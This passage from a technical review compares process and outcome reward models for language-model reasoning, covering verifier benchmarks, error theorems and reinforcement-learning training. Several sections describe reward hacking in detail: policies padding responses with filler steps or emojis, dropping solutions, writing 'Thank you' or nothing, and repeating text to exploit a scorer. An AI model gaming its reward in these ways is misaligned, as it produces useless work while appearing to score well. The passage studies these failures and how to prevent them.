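Correlation between neighbouring steps slows the growth in the chance of rejection, but the chance in the second row still reaches 87% at 500 steps. Errors that depend on the whole response cap the chance of rejection, but they make the PRM reject almost every long response in the unfamiliar style, however good it is.

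False alarms do less harm in best-of-N selection than with a fixed threshold because best-of-N only compares candidates. If all the candidates have about the same length and number of false alarms, the best one can still score highest. The risk of selecting a flawed response is greatest when the sound responses are longer than the flawed ones, or contain mistakes that are corrected in later steps.

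### The early case for step labels

In 2023, *Let's Verify Step by Step* made a strong case for process supervision, training a reward model on step labels instead of outcomes. OpenAI fine-tuned a PRM and an ORM from GPT-4, then used each to choose from up to 1,860 solutions per problem on 500 MATH problems. The ORM did slightly better than a majority vote. The PRM did much better than both, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. On 234 questions from recent mathematics, physics and chemistry exams, the PRM's choices were right 72.9% of the time, the ORM's 63.8% and the majority vote's 61.3%.

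The ORM and the PRM were trained on very different data. The ORM's training set had 100 random solutions per problem and was about ten times as large as PRM800K. For most of PRM800K, OpenAI showed labelers wrong solutions that its latest PRM rated highly, because these revealed the PRM's mistakes. OpenAI therefore ran a smaller experiment in which it used the large PRM to label solutions and trained all the reward models on the same ones. Reward models trained with step labels did better than those trained with outcome labels at every dataset size.

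OpenAI's explanation is that step labels make credit assignment easier. When a solution is wrong, the label used to train an ORM shows only that there is an error somewhere. Most solutions to hard problems contain an error, so this label adds little information, whereas a step label shows where the error is.

Several conditions favoured the PRM. The set of human labels was large, carefully checked and costly. A single model, trained to put each step on its own line, wrote all the solutions. The labellers marked only about eleven steps per solution. All the training problems came from one mathematics dataset, and the exam questions were in closely related subjects. An earlier comparison on grade-school problems had found similar accuracy with both kinds of supervision, which OpenAI attributes to the smaller number of step labels.

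### Four verifiers in fourteen domains

Lee and colleagues tested whether the advantage of PRMs extends beyond these conditions. They compared four verifiers, models that score responses, using the same training and evaluation procedure:

- A discriminative ORM reads the full response and outputs the probability that the answer is right.
- A discriminative PRM outputs a probability for each step, and the minimum becomes the response's score.
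- A generative ORM writes out a check of the full response and ends with "Yes" or "No". Its score is the probability of "Yes", averaged over several written checks.
- A generative PRM writes a verdict on each step, stops at the first error and then gives a final verdict, which it scores in the same way.

In mathematics, where the verifiers were trained on PRM800K, the results mostly agreed with OpenAI's. The discriminative PRM beat the discriminative ORM, and the smaller of the two discriminative ORMs lost to a majority vote. Both generative verifiers beat the discriminative ones, and the generative ORM did slightly better than the generative PRM.

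The team then trained the verifiers on MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions with up to ten options and covers 14 domains, including law, history, health and engineering. Human step labels would have been too expensive, so Llama-3.1-70B labeled the steps. The table shows each verifier's accuracy when choosing among sixteen responses.

| Model that wrote the responses | Majority vote | Discriminative ORM | Discriminative PRM | Generative ORM | Generative PRM |
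|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4% | 61.1% | 60.3% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 70.1% | 67.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5% | 64.9% | 64.9% | 70.0% | 64.3% |

The discriminative ORM matched the discriminative PRM, and the generative ORM beat every other verifier by 2.0 to 5.6 points. The pattern held when the verifiers were built on two other base models, and changing the PRMs' training settings made little difference. Without further training, the generative ORM also did best on graduate-level science questions. On medical and legal questions, it beat the generative PRM on responses from one model and roughly matched it on responses from another.

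The generative ORM needs much more compute than the discriminative verifiers, taking 0.057 seconds per response against 0.0005 for each of them. Its lead over the discriminative PRM therefore comes from writing out a check as well as from using outcome labels. The fairer comparison is with the generative PRM, which took 0.031 seconds and scored 2.6 to 5.6 points lower.

*Logical Reasoning with Outcome Reward Models for Test-Time Scaling* (Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi, 2025) also found that ORMs can beat a majority vote in deductive logic, but it did not test a PRM.

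### The theorems about length

Lee and colleagues support their results with theorems about how a verifier's error depends on the number of steps, T. They assume that a response is correct only if every step is. Its true probability of being correct is then the product of the step probabilities uₜ. A PRM multiplies its own estimates ûₜ, so its total error on a logarithmic scale is

Δ = Σₜ (log ûₜ − log uₜ)

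The theorem for discriminative PRMs is that

average of Δ² ≥ (σ² − 2kρ) · T

Here σ² is a lower limit on the average variance of the step errors. The bound requires that errors more than k steps apart are uncorrelated and that the covariance between closer errors is at least −ρ. It also requires σ² to exceed 2kρ, so that neighbouring errors cannot cancel too much. A generative PRM's verdict on each step also depends on the check it happens to write, which adds a variance τ² per step and raises the bound to (σ² + τ² − 2kρ) · T.

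For example, suppose the step errors on the logarithmic scale are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The product is then typically off by a factor of about 1.2 after 10 steps, 1.6 after 100 and 5 after 1,000. Positive correlation makes the product even less accurate, because errors in the same direction add up faster. It has the opposite effect on false alarms, because clustering makes a sound response less likely to contain any.

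For ORMs, the theorem gives an upper bound that does not contain T:

average of squared log-error ≤ τ²ₒᵣₘ + β²ₒᵣₘ

The first term bounds the variance of the ORM's error, and the second is its average squared bias. Lee and colleagues assume that the variance bound does not depend on length, and they do not show that the bias stays constant as responses grow. An ORM could therefore miss more errors in a response of 50,000 tokens than in one of 500 without contradicting the theorem. They derive the growth in PRM error from assumptions about single steps, but they largely assume that ORM error is stable.

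The theorems also use the product, whereas the experiments use the minimum. With a geometric mean, the log-error would be divided by T, and its random part would shrink as the response grew. The theorems assume that a correct response has no wrong steps, so they do not cover responses that contain a mistake and later correct it.

### Recovery, length and label noise

Lee and colleagues tested recovery separately, using ProcessBench. In 15.3% of its solutions, the final answer was right but human annotators marked at least one step as wrong. Both PRMs did badly on these solutions, and both ORMs did better. Larger base models improved the ORMs but made the PRMs worse. The team suggests that larger PRMs may more closely follow the assumption in their training that every step after an error is wrong.

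Lee and colleagues treat these solutions as self-corrected, but some probably reach the right answer without correcting the error. A PRM that rejects such a solution is right about the reasoning, but the test counts the rejection as wrong. All the solutions in this test had right answers, so a verifier that accepted everything would have got a perfect score.

In a further test, the team kept the last step of each solution and replaced the earlier ones with steps from other solutions. The ORMs' scores dropped sharply, especially with the larger base model, so the scores do depend on the reasoning and are unlikely to reflect only how familiar the answer is. But noticing that a solution's steps don't belong together is much easier than finding one subtle error.

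On MMLU-Pro, both PRMs lost more accuracy than the ORMs as the number of steps rose. The team also correlated each verifier's gain over a majority vote with the average number of steps in each domain:

| Verifier | Correlation between gain and length |
|---|---|
| Discriminative PRM | −0.058 |
| Generative PRM | −0.608 |
| Discriminative ORM | +0.316 |
| Generative ORM | +0.399 |

With 14 domains, a correlation must exceed about 0.53 in absolute value to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Only the generative PRM's correlation meets this threshold, and the discriminative PRM's is practically zero. The domains also differ in many ways besides length.

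The generative PRM's decline may be partly due to a shortage of long responses in its training data. QwQ-32B wrote the example checks, and the team kept only those that agreed with the existing labels. A check for the generative PRM had to match the labels on every step up to the first error, which is harder for long responses. The filter kept only 28% of the responses, compared with 51% for the generative ORM, and removed mostly long ones. But when the team relaxed the filter to keep 45.5%, accuracy rose by only about half a point, so the shortage explains at most part of the decline.

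To test the effect of wrong labels, Lee and colleagues randomly flipped some of the human step labels in PRM800K. The discriminative PRM got much worse, while the generative PRM was more robust. Discriminative PRMs train only up to the first step labelled as an error, so flipping one early label can also remove all the later steps from training. Using Gemini 2.0 Flash to replace about 60% of the step labels raised the discriminative PRM's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 65.6% to 66.6%, about a point above the discriminative ORM. Poor labels may therefore partly explain its earlier tie with the ORM.

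The team trained every verifier by supervised learning, using small add-on weights instead of full fine-tuning, and none of them could use tools. Reinforcement learning might have changed the ranking. The responses were also short by current standards, and the longest group in the analysis of accuracy by length began at 14 steps. The results show that PRMs can lose their advantage outside mathematics, but provide only indirect evidence about responses with hundreds of steps.

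### PRMs that allow for recovery

One way to address these problems is to design PRMs for self-correcting reasoning. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) measured how much existing PRMs needed this by testing them on two sets of responses that reached the right answer. In one set every step was correct, and in the other the model made a mistake and then corrected it. The table shows how often three open PRMs judged the responses correct.

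| PRM | No errors | Corrected errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

This test is better evidence about recovery than the one on ProcessBench, because the responses in the second set actually correct themselves. The Qwen PRM drops only ten points, so a PRM without a special design can handle these responses fairly well.

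The paper also found that two completers gave the same Monte Carlo label to only 79% of steps, and that they agreed less on responses with more steps. The team instead had a language model label the steps, under rules that allow a step to be correct even if it follows an error. They trained a PRM on 1.7 million of these labels and used only the last step's score, which avoids accumulation across steps. When choosing among 64 responses, this PRM reached 81.6% on MATH problems, compared with 77.8% for the best existing PRM. On the 2024 AIME, it only tied with Math-Shepherd's PRM.

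Gan and colleagues' PRM predicts the chance that each step will break or repair the reasoning. They tested it on responses from six newer models, including a small Qwen model trained to reason on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They measured best-of-N accuracy on MATH problems, averaged over values of N from 8 to 128.

| Reward model | Training labels | DeepSeek-trained Qwen model | Average over six models |
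|---|---|---|---|
| None (random choice) | None | 51.6% | 64.4% |
| Standard PRM | Steps | 46.0% | 69.1% |
| Outcome-trained value model | Outcomes | 62.4% | 73.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | Steps, many more | 61.0% | 74.1% |
| Gan and colleagues' PRM | Steps and outcomes | 63.3% | 74.4% |

Choosing among the DeepSeek-trained model's responses with the standard PRM gave worse results than choosing at random. A likely cause is that the standard PRM was trained on PRM800K, which has no labelled examples of recovery. It also used only a fifth of that dataset. Accumulation cannot be the cause, because all the PRMs in this test used only the last step's score. The Qwen PRM did much better, which suggests that more and better step labels can make up for most of the standard PRM's weakness.

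Gan and colleagues' design changes how step probabilities accumulate over a response. If every step of a sound response gets a break probability of 0.02 and a repair probability of zero, the predicted probability that the reasoning is valid falls to 0.13 after 100 steps, just as it would if step scores of 0.98 were multiplied together. With a repair probability of 0.1, it levels off at 0.83. But if the PRM predicts repairs where there are none, its score will also recover after a real error that the response never fixes.

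Removing the repair probability lowered average best-of-N accuracy by only 0.8 points, from 74.4% to 73.6%. Training on outcomes alone gave 74.2%, so step labels barely improved the choice among finished responses. They helped more when the PRM scored unfinished responses. Training without them lowered results by 2.7 points in beam search, which extends several partial responses and keeps the best at each step, and by 9.6 points on ProcessBench.

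A PRM can also use later steps to judge earlier ones. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) gives its PRM the later steps as well as the PRM's own verdicts on the earlier ones. Including the later steps reduced the share of cases in which the PRM placed the first error at the wrong step from 37.6% to 15.7%. *GPRM* attributes most of this improvement to detours that looked like errors until a later step used them. Removing the later steps lowered F1 on ProcessBench from 72.3 to 56.3, but lowered the score on PRMBench, another test of error detection, by only 1.3 points.

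The gain in choosing among finished responses was modest. With eight responses per problem, the 4-billion-parameter version averaged 50.1% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 49.6% for the best earlier PRM and 48.0% for a majority vote. Including later steps raised token use by 16% here, where the full responses already existed. In a step-by-step search, including them raised accuracy from 48.6% to 55.0%, but it also raised token use by 72% because the policy had to finish every candidate before the PRM could judge its next step.

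GPRM's training includes few direct examples of a response recovering from an error. PRM800K has no labels after the first error, so the team generated continuations from the erroneous steps and kept only those that ended in a wrong answer. The PRM could therefore learn to treat a wrong ending as evidence of an earlier error without learning to recognise an error that a later step repairs. The accuracy tests also used responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is not a long-reasoning model.

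*The Weakest Link Tells It All* proposes removing the claims a response has retracted and judging only those it still relies on. This would prevent a corrected mistake from counting against the final answer, but the paper only outlines the idea and restricts its main method to reasoning without backtracking.

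## What happens when a model is trained on step rewards

A scorer's errors do much more harm in training than in choosing among finished responses. When the scorer only chooses, the policy stays fixed, so its responses resemble the ones the scorer learned from, and a scoring error leads to at most one bad choice. Training changes the policy in whatever way raises the score, and exploiting the scorer's errors raises it just as well as better reasoning does.

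Suppose a PRM overrates an odd pattern that the policy writes once in 10,000 responses. With best-of-8 selection, the pattern appears on fewer than one problem in a thousand. In a training run with 512 responses per update, the number DeepSeek used, it appears about once every twenty updates. Each time, the update makes the pattern more likely, so it appears and is rewarded more often. A PRM's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work in training, where its worst errors matter most.

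In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a PRM on PRM800K that did well on the usual tests. Its F1 on ProcessBench averaged 57.5, and using it to choose among 1,024 solutions to each MATH problem raised accuracy from 42.4% to 62.6%, five points above a majority vote. But when they rewarded a policy with the sum of the PRM's scores, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the policy averaged about 30% on five mathematics benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training.

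A fixed scorer also becomes less accurate as the policy changes. In *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tracked how well PRMs distinguished correct responses from wrong ones during training. A fixed PRM started out accurate but gradually declined, while PRMs continually updated on the policy's latest responses improved. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* argues that researchers should evaluate PRMs by their effect on policy learning, because that is their ultimate purpose.

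### Why summed scores reward padding

Reinforcement learning normally maximises the sum of all rewards in a response, so a long wrong response can score higher than a short correct one. Suppose each plausible step gets a reward of 0.9 and a correct answer adds 1. A wrong response with forty plausible steps then gets 36, while a correct one with ten gets 10. Errors also have little effect on the total, because a false step that gets 0.2 instead of 0.9 lowers it by only 0.7, and one extra filler step more than makes up for that.

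Giving the step scores less weight shrinks this incentive but doesn't remove it. At a weight of 0.01, the thirty extra steps still add 0.27, so padding raises the expected reward unless it lowers the chance of a correct answer by more than 27 percentage points. Subtracting the group mean doesn't help, because the longest responses in the group stay above the mean.

Subtracting a constant from every step score can reverse the incentive to add steps. If the constant is 0.95, a plausible step that scored 0.9 earns −0.05, so forty steps earn −2 and ten earn −0.5, and the policy gets more reward by stopping early. Summed scores therefore push the number of steps up or down unless the typical step earns almost exactly zero, and both failures occur in practice.

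### Rewarding the change in score

Potential-based shaping removes the incentive to pad. A potential Φ assigns a number to every prefix, such as a PRM's score or a critic's prediction, and each step earns the change it makes:

reward for a step = Φ(prefix after the step) − Φ(prefix before it)

The sum of these rewards is Φ(end) − Φ(start), because the intermediate potentials cancel, as a critic's predictions do at λ=1. A filler step that leaves the score at 0.9 gets zero reward, and the rewards for a detour that lowers the score and then restores it sum to zero.

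The full guarantee also requires every finished response to have the same potential, normally 0. The total reward is then R − Φ(start), where R is the outcome reward. Since Φ(start) is the same for every response to a problem, shaping shifts the expected reward of all policies by the same amount and cannot change which policy is best. This holds even if the potential is wrong. If the finished response keeps its PRM score instead, the total is R + Φ(end) − Φ(start). Padding alone still adds no reward, but the policy can increase its reward by ending in a way that the PRM scores too highly.

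The guarantee also limits what shaping can achieve. From a prefix s onwards, the rewards add up to R − Φ(s), which is the λ=1 credit with Φ in place of the critic. The average update is therefore the same as with the outcome reward alone, and even a perfect potential can only reduce the noise around that average. The progress rewards of Setlur and colleagues change the average update because they credit each step with the change it makes to the prover's chance of success and leave out the later changes that would cancel it.

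The guarantee covers only which policy is best, and training may still fail to find that policy. A wrong potential can make learning much slower. By the earlier formula for a critic's error, the average squared credit at a prefix with a true value of 0.9 is 0.09 if the potential is also 0.9 and 0.73 if it is 0.1, so the policy needs many more samples in the second case. The cancellation also fails if a method credits each step only with the rewards that follow soon after it. If a PRM wrongly raised its score at the false claim in the five-step example, training would then reinforce the claim, because the later drop in score would come too late to count.

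### Repetition under PRM rewards

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, saw the padding problem in practice. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO, weighting a correct answer by 5 and each PRM score by 1. The policy learned to write more and more steps that contributed nothing, some of them a single word or an emoji, and one response earned a total of 146.

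The PRM's scores for these steps were not far off. In that response, it gave 0.93 to 0.98 to the opening steps, which were short and generic ("Understand pattern"), but only 0.12 to 0.20 to the nonsense at the end. The nonsense still raised the total reward, because any positive score adds to it. A more accurate PRM would have helped only if it had scored useless steps at practically zero.

Gao and colleagues proposed two repairs. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each score and caps the result at zero:

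reward = min(score − η, 0)

Most steps then earn nothing and bad steps earn a penalty, so extra steps can never raise the total reward. Delta gives each step its score minus the next step's score, except for the last two steps. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets only the outcome reward. For any step before the last, the rewards from that step onwards add up to its score plus the weighted outcome reward.

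Delta resembles potential-based shaping, but it subtracts the next step's score instead of the previous one, so unlike shaping it changes what the policy learns. It trains each step on its own score, counted once. This leaves some incentive to postpone the last step, because every earlier step receives its own score on top of the outcome reward. Adding Clip removes this incentive, since a good step then receives zero wherever it appears.

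The table shows accuracy on MATH, first when the policy always takes its most probable token and then when it samples.

| Reward | Most probable token | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Outcome only | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| Outcome and ORM score | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| Outcome and summed PRM scores, first epoch | 11.2% | 14.7% |
| Outcome and normalised PRM scores, second epoch | 29.7% | 27.1% |
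| Outcome and normalised PRM scores, fifth epoch | 12.4% | 12.8% |
| Outcome and PRM scores with Clip | 30.3% | 28.4% |
| Outcome and PRM scores with Delta | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| Outcome and PRM scores with both | 31.4% | 28.2% |

The outcome reward model made no difference, probably because the true outcome was already available. Training on summed scores from the process reward model left the policy worse than before training. Normalising the scores, as *DeepSeekMath* does, only delayed the collapse. Clip and Delta prevented it, but the combination beat the plain outcome reward by only about one point.

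On five other Qwen models, adding PRM scores with both repairs also improved on the outcome reward in nearly every comparison. Two common remedies for excessive length, a fixed penalty per step and normalisation by length, did worse in tests on artificially padded solutions. With enough repetition, each could still give the padded version a higher reward than the original.

### DeepSeek's reasons for dropping PRMs

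*DeepSeek-R1*, published in January 2025, lists PRMs among the company's unsuccessful attempts. *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons:

1. It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
2. It is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may not be good enough, and human labelling does not scale.
3. A learned PRM inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes extra compute and complicates the whole process.

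DeepSeek acknowledged that a process reward model is good at reranking a policy's top responses and guiding a search, but found its benefits in large-scale reinforcement learning too limited to justify the added computation.

Later work gives some support for the first reason. In *PRPO*, Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026) combined an outcome reward with scores from the Qwen team's PRM and varied only how they cut responses into steps. Cutting where the policy was most uncertain about the next token gave 64.4% on MATH problems, compared with 29.8% for cutting at regular intervals and 2.4% for cutting at random. A method this sensitive to step boundaries would be risky on long, loosely structured reasoning.

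The third reason, reward hacking, applies to learned scorers in general, and DeepSeek also avoided learned outcome models for reasoning tasks because of it. In the last stage of training, DeepSeek did use a preference model to score whole responses to general questions, but only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

DeepSeek's account is weak evidence about PRMs in general. It gives no figures for these attempts and does not describe the PRM, its training data or how its scores entered the reward. If DeepSeek summed normalised scores, as it did in its earlier method, the results of Gao and colleagues suggest that this choice alone could have ruined training. DeepSeek also made the attempts early in the project, and cautions that they do not show that PRMs cannot work. Still, a company with large-scale experience found the outcome reward simpler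 and good enough.

### Taking the minimum

Cheng and colleagues blame the sum. Researchers who use a PRM to choose among responses often rank them by their lowest step score, yet training normally adds the scores up. Their method, PURE, uses the minimum in training as well. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its return, and later steps get zero. In practice, PURE approximates this by reweighting the scores before adding them:

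new reward for step i = rᵢ · exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

With the temperature T at 0.1, the lowest score gets almost all the weight. If every step scores 0.9, the total is 0.9 whether there are ten steps or forty. If one of those steps scores 0.2 instead, the total drops to 0.2 or slightly more.

The team trained three Qwen models on about 8,000 MATH problems. Each run used PRM scores alone, the outcome reward alone, or PRM scores on all the problems plus the outcome reward on a random tenth of them. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

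| Base model | Before training | PRM only | Outcome only | PRM and some outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 49.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

Training the policy on PRM scores alone worked about as well as training it on the outcome reward, even though the PRM-only training used no reference answers. It still relied indirectly on human judgement, because the PRM had been trained on human step labels for problems from the same dataset.

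The best result, 53.3%, depends heavily on one small benchmark. On AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, the combined method scored 82.5% and the outcome reward 60.0%, a difference of nine problems. Excluding AMC23 reduces the combined method's average lead for the model with that result from 5.0 points to 0.6. For the other two models, the lead stays above 3 points, so the combination probably helps. The team also reports the best saved checkpoint of each run, so its scores don't show any later decline.

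In PURE, runs with PRM scores reached the same accuracy on MATH problems in about 30% of the training steps that runs with the outcome reward needed. The saving in time is smaller, because the PRM has to score every response. In Ding and colleagues' set-up, scoring lengthened a training step from 47 to 81 seconds. If PURE's steps slowed down by the same factor, matching the outcome reward's accuracy would take about half the time, but it would also require hardware to run the PRM.

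The collapse under summed scores was also less general than the paper's title suggests. It occurred when at most 800 problems had reference answers. According to *Logs of PURE*, the team's published training records, training on summed scores was stable when all 8,000 problems had reference answers, and the model averaged 51.2%. In a separate comparison of data sizes, the records list 50.9% for PRM scores with the same 8,000 answers. Taking the minimum therefore seems to matter most when few problems have reference answers.

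### Three ways to hack a PRM

Cheng and colleagues describe three kinds of reward hacking. The first is thinking without solving. Their PRM gave high scores to steps that only discussed how to approach a problem and low scores to wrong steps in the solution. When trained to maximize the sum of these scores, the policy learned to keep the discussion and drop the solution.

Another problem came from the baseline, which subtracted the average step score of the other responses from each step's score. A response with more steps therefore lost more, even if its total score was the same. The policy learned to write everything as one very long step, so the PRM had no separate steps to compare.

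In the last kind of reward hacking, the policy wrote almost nothing, answering with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or an empty response. The PRM scores each step from left to right, without information about whether anything follows, so a polite phrase can score well because it contains no error. Taking the minimum does not prevent this and may encourage it, since a response with fewer steps has fewer chances of a low score. With PRM scores alone, this hacking appeared at training step 270, and the team saw it in every such run. Giving a tenth of the problems an outcome reward prevented it.

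Ding and colleagues saw a similar collapse when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on PRM scores alone. Responses got shorter until only meaningless strings were left. Scores were relative to a mean, so good reasoning that scored below it counted as bad. Ding and colleagues suggest that below-average scores on early steps make the model less likely to produce those steps, and therefore less likely to reach any good continuation that follows them.

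### Step rewards learned from outcomes

Cui and colleagues avoid both step labels and a fixed scorer. Their method, PRIME, builds on *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which showed that a model trained to score whole responses can also provide a score for each token. The scorer is a language model π_φ, and a frozen copy of the starting model, π_ref, serves as a reference. The reward for a token is

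r(token) = β · log(π_φ(token | prefix) / π_ref(token | prefix))

and the score of the response is the sum over its tokens. Training adjusts π_φ so that the sigmoid of this sum predicts whether the response is correct. Tokens that are typical of correct responses become more probable under π_φ and so earn positive rewards.

Each token has a tiny effect on PRIME's predicted success rate. PRIME sets β to 0.05, so the log-ratios must add up to about 44 to predict a 90% success rate. In a response of 1,000 tokens, each token would then be about 4.5% more probable on average under π_φ than under π_ref. TPPO's critic also sums contributions from every token, but it learns to predict the outcome from every prefix, whereas PRIME trains only the total at the end.

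Since the scorer needs only outcome labels, PRIME can update it on the policy's own responses throughout training. Each round goes as follows:

1. The policy writes four responses to each problem, and a program checks the answers.
2. PRIME discards problems that are too easy or too hard for the policy.
3. The scorer assigns token rewards and then learns from the new outcomes.
4. The policy trains on the token rewards and the outcome reward together.

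The scorer starts out identical to the reference model, so all token rewards are initially zero. This worked better than starting from a PRM trained on 500,000 additional responses, even when the team kept updating that PRM too. Cui and colleagues suspect that the additional responses, which came from other models, differed too much from the policy's own.

After 240 training steps on a 7-billion-parameter model, PRIME averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks, compared with 36.9% for the same algorithm with outcome rewards alone. It reached the outcome-only run's training reward in 40% as many steps. Adding PRIME also raised GRPO's average from 36.1% to 37.8% and PPO's from 35.8% to 39.4%.

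These gains look like evidence for token-level credit, but the algebra suggests another reading. Let v be the sum of token rewards up to a given prefix. With no discounting, the rewards from that prefix to the end add up to v(whole response) − v(prefix), so a token's credit is

R + v(whole response) − v(prefix)

The last term depends only on the prefix, so it is just a baseline. On average, then, the token rewards have the same effect as adding a single number, v(whole response), to the outcome reward. (The main version of PRIME also subtracts a constant for every remaining token, which adds an effect of length.)

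One of the paper's experiments separates the two terms. Plain outcome rewards gave 36.0%, using v(prefix) only as a baseline gave 36.6%, and using the full token rewards gave 37.8%. The last two differ only in v(whole response), so much of PRIME's benefit may come from a better score for the response as a whole. Such a score can separate correct responses that resemble the policy's other successes from lucky ones. Gao and colleagues got no benefit from an ORM, but theirs was fixed, while PRIME's scorer keeps learning from the current policy.

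The PRPO experiments gave a similar result. Ding and colleagues compared their step-level method with a simple alternative that adds the average PRM score to the outcome reward and gives every token the same credit. On 500 MATH problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 61.2% with GRPO, 64.0% with the average PRM score and 64.4% with step-level credit. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 69.8%, 71.0% and 72.0%. Most of the gain over GRPO came from adding the average PRM score. With step-level credit, the smaller model solved two more problems and the larger model solved five more.

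### How much weight step rewards can bear

Few researchers have varied the weight of step rewards while holding everything else fixed. Cheng and colleagues did so once, doubling the PRM scores in a Qwen2.5-7B run that also used outcome rewards. Training collapsed at step 365. Shortly before, the policy had begun to write long, highly repetitive responses that still ended in the right answer. The outcome reward counted them as correct, and the PRM did not penalise the repetition. Within five updates, repetition dominated the policy's responses. Scoring such responses as wrong hardly helped, because the policy learned forms of repetition that the repetition detector missed.

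The balance between step rewards and outcome rewards also depends on how many training problems have reference answers. In *Logs of PURE*, models trained with PRM scores on 8,000 problems reached an average accuracy of 48.3% with 80 reference answers, 53.3% with 800 and 50.9% with all 8,000. The drop between 800 and 8,000 may well be chance, since most of it comes from AMC23 alone.

Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026), in *Does the Model Use What It Cites?*, ran a more direct test. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions about short videos of colliding objects. The model reasoned in one to seven steps, each with a sub-question, an answer, and the time and place in the video that supported it. Their process reward measured whether the model pointed to the right place, whether removing a step made the right answer less likely, and whether the steps matched a reference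 chain. In most runs, they applied this reward to the whole response. In two others, they distributed it over the tokens of each step, with a weight of 0.3 or 1.0.

| Training | Runs | Accuracy | Overlap with the correct location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 1 | 85.1% | 0.679 |
| GRPO with outcome and format rewards | 3 | 87.0% | 0.660 |
| With process rewards for the whole response | 2 | 86.7% | 0.667 |
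| With step-level credit, weight 0.3 | 1 | 86.7% | 0.658 |
| With step-level credit, weight 1.0 | 1 | 84.2% | 0.607 |

At a weight of 1.0, step-level credit lowered the training reward, moved the policy ten times as far from its starting point, and kept the gradients at the maximum allowed. The final model was less accurate than before reinforcement learning. At a weight of 0.3, training was stable, but accuracy was no higher than with plain GRPO.

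Noisy labels are unlikely to explain this result. The reference chains came from programs that reproduced the dataset's answers on all of more than 250,000 checks, so the step rewards were based on much better information than a typical PRM provides. But each weight had only one run, and random variation between runs was large enough to mislead. In one comparison, process rewards seemed to clearly improve the model's pointing, by 0.017, but a second run of plain GRPO then differed from the first by 0.015. With 1,000 training steps and so few runs, Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy could not rule out a small benefit. Their chains were also at most a few hundred tokens long, so the right weight for responses of tens of thousands of tokens remains untested.

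## Why one score for the whole response can work better

A single outcome score gives many steps the wrong credit. In the five-step example, the false claim gets +0.5, and restating the problem gets as much credit as the key idea. Yet models trained on outcome scores have often done about as well as models trained on step rewards, because outcome credit is noisy in any one response but right on average. A critic or PRM that misjudges a step tends to misjudge it the same way every time, and more data does not remove that error.

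### Noise that averages out and errors that do not

With a baseline of 0.5, the false claim gets −0.3 on average, because 80% of the responses that make it fail. The average step from the same prefix succeeds 80% of the time and gets +0.3. The claim therefore scores 0.6 below the average step, which is its true advantage. The baseline is wrong for this prefix, but the error shifts the score of every step the policy could take there by the same amount, so it does not affect the comparison.

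At λ=0, a critic credits the claim with the predicted value after it minus the predicted value before it. An error in the earlier prediction is harmless on average for the same reason as a wrong baseline, but an error in the later prediction affects only responses that make the claim. Suppose the claim sounds convincing, and the critic's prediction rises from 0.8 before it to 0.9 after it. The claim then gets +0.1 in every response, whether or not the answer turns out right, and training makes it more common. Sampling more responses would not average out this error, because the claim would get the same +0.1 each time.

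A biased critic can still be the better guide when data is scarce. The outcomes of responses that contain the claim have a standard deviation of 0.4, so after n such responses, the standard error of the claim's average credit is 0.4/√n. If the critic's credit for the claim is always off by b, outcome credit becomes more accurate once

n > 0.16/b²

For an error of 0.1, this takes 16 responses. For an error of 0.01, it takes 1,600.

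In practice, long prefixes rarely repeat, so the policy has to average over similar ones. Some of a critic's errors vary randomly between similar prefixes, and those average out too. A critic that keeps learning from outcomes can correct the remaining errors, but it corrects small ones slowly because they have little effect on its loss, and the policy changes in the meantime.

Outcome credit is also accurate on average only with respect to the reward, so sampling more responses won't stop it from reinforcing a flawed step that leads to the right answer.

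### The price in samples

Suppose a response contains 1,000 choices, each between two equally likely options. In 999 of them, both options are equally good. In the remaining one, the better option leads to a right answer 60% of the time and the other 40%. Perfect step credit would push the policy towards the better option in every response and leave the other 999 choices alone.

Outcome credit gives all 1,000 chosen options in a response the same score, +0.5 or −0.5. After about 100 responses, the push towards the better option at the one choice that matters is twice its standard error. Over those responses, the policy also drifts at random on each of the other 999 choices, typically about half as far. Longer responses add more of this drift, and halving it relative to the push takes four times as many responses.

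Outcome credit works best when it is easy to generate and grade many responses, and when the step scores have large systematic errors. Both conditions have often held in mathematics, where a program can check any number of final answers.

### The step-level signal inside GRPO

Some of this averaging happens within a single GRPO group. Suppose four responses earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the first three begin with the same 40 tokens. Without the division by the standard deviation, GRPO gives these tokens a weight of +0.5 in two responses and −0.5 in the third. Each token follows the same prefix in all three, so the three updates to its probability differ only in their weights, which add up to +0.5.

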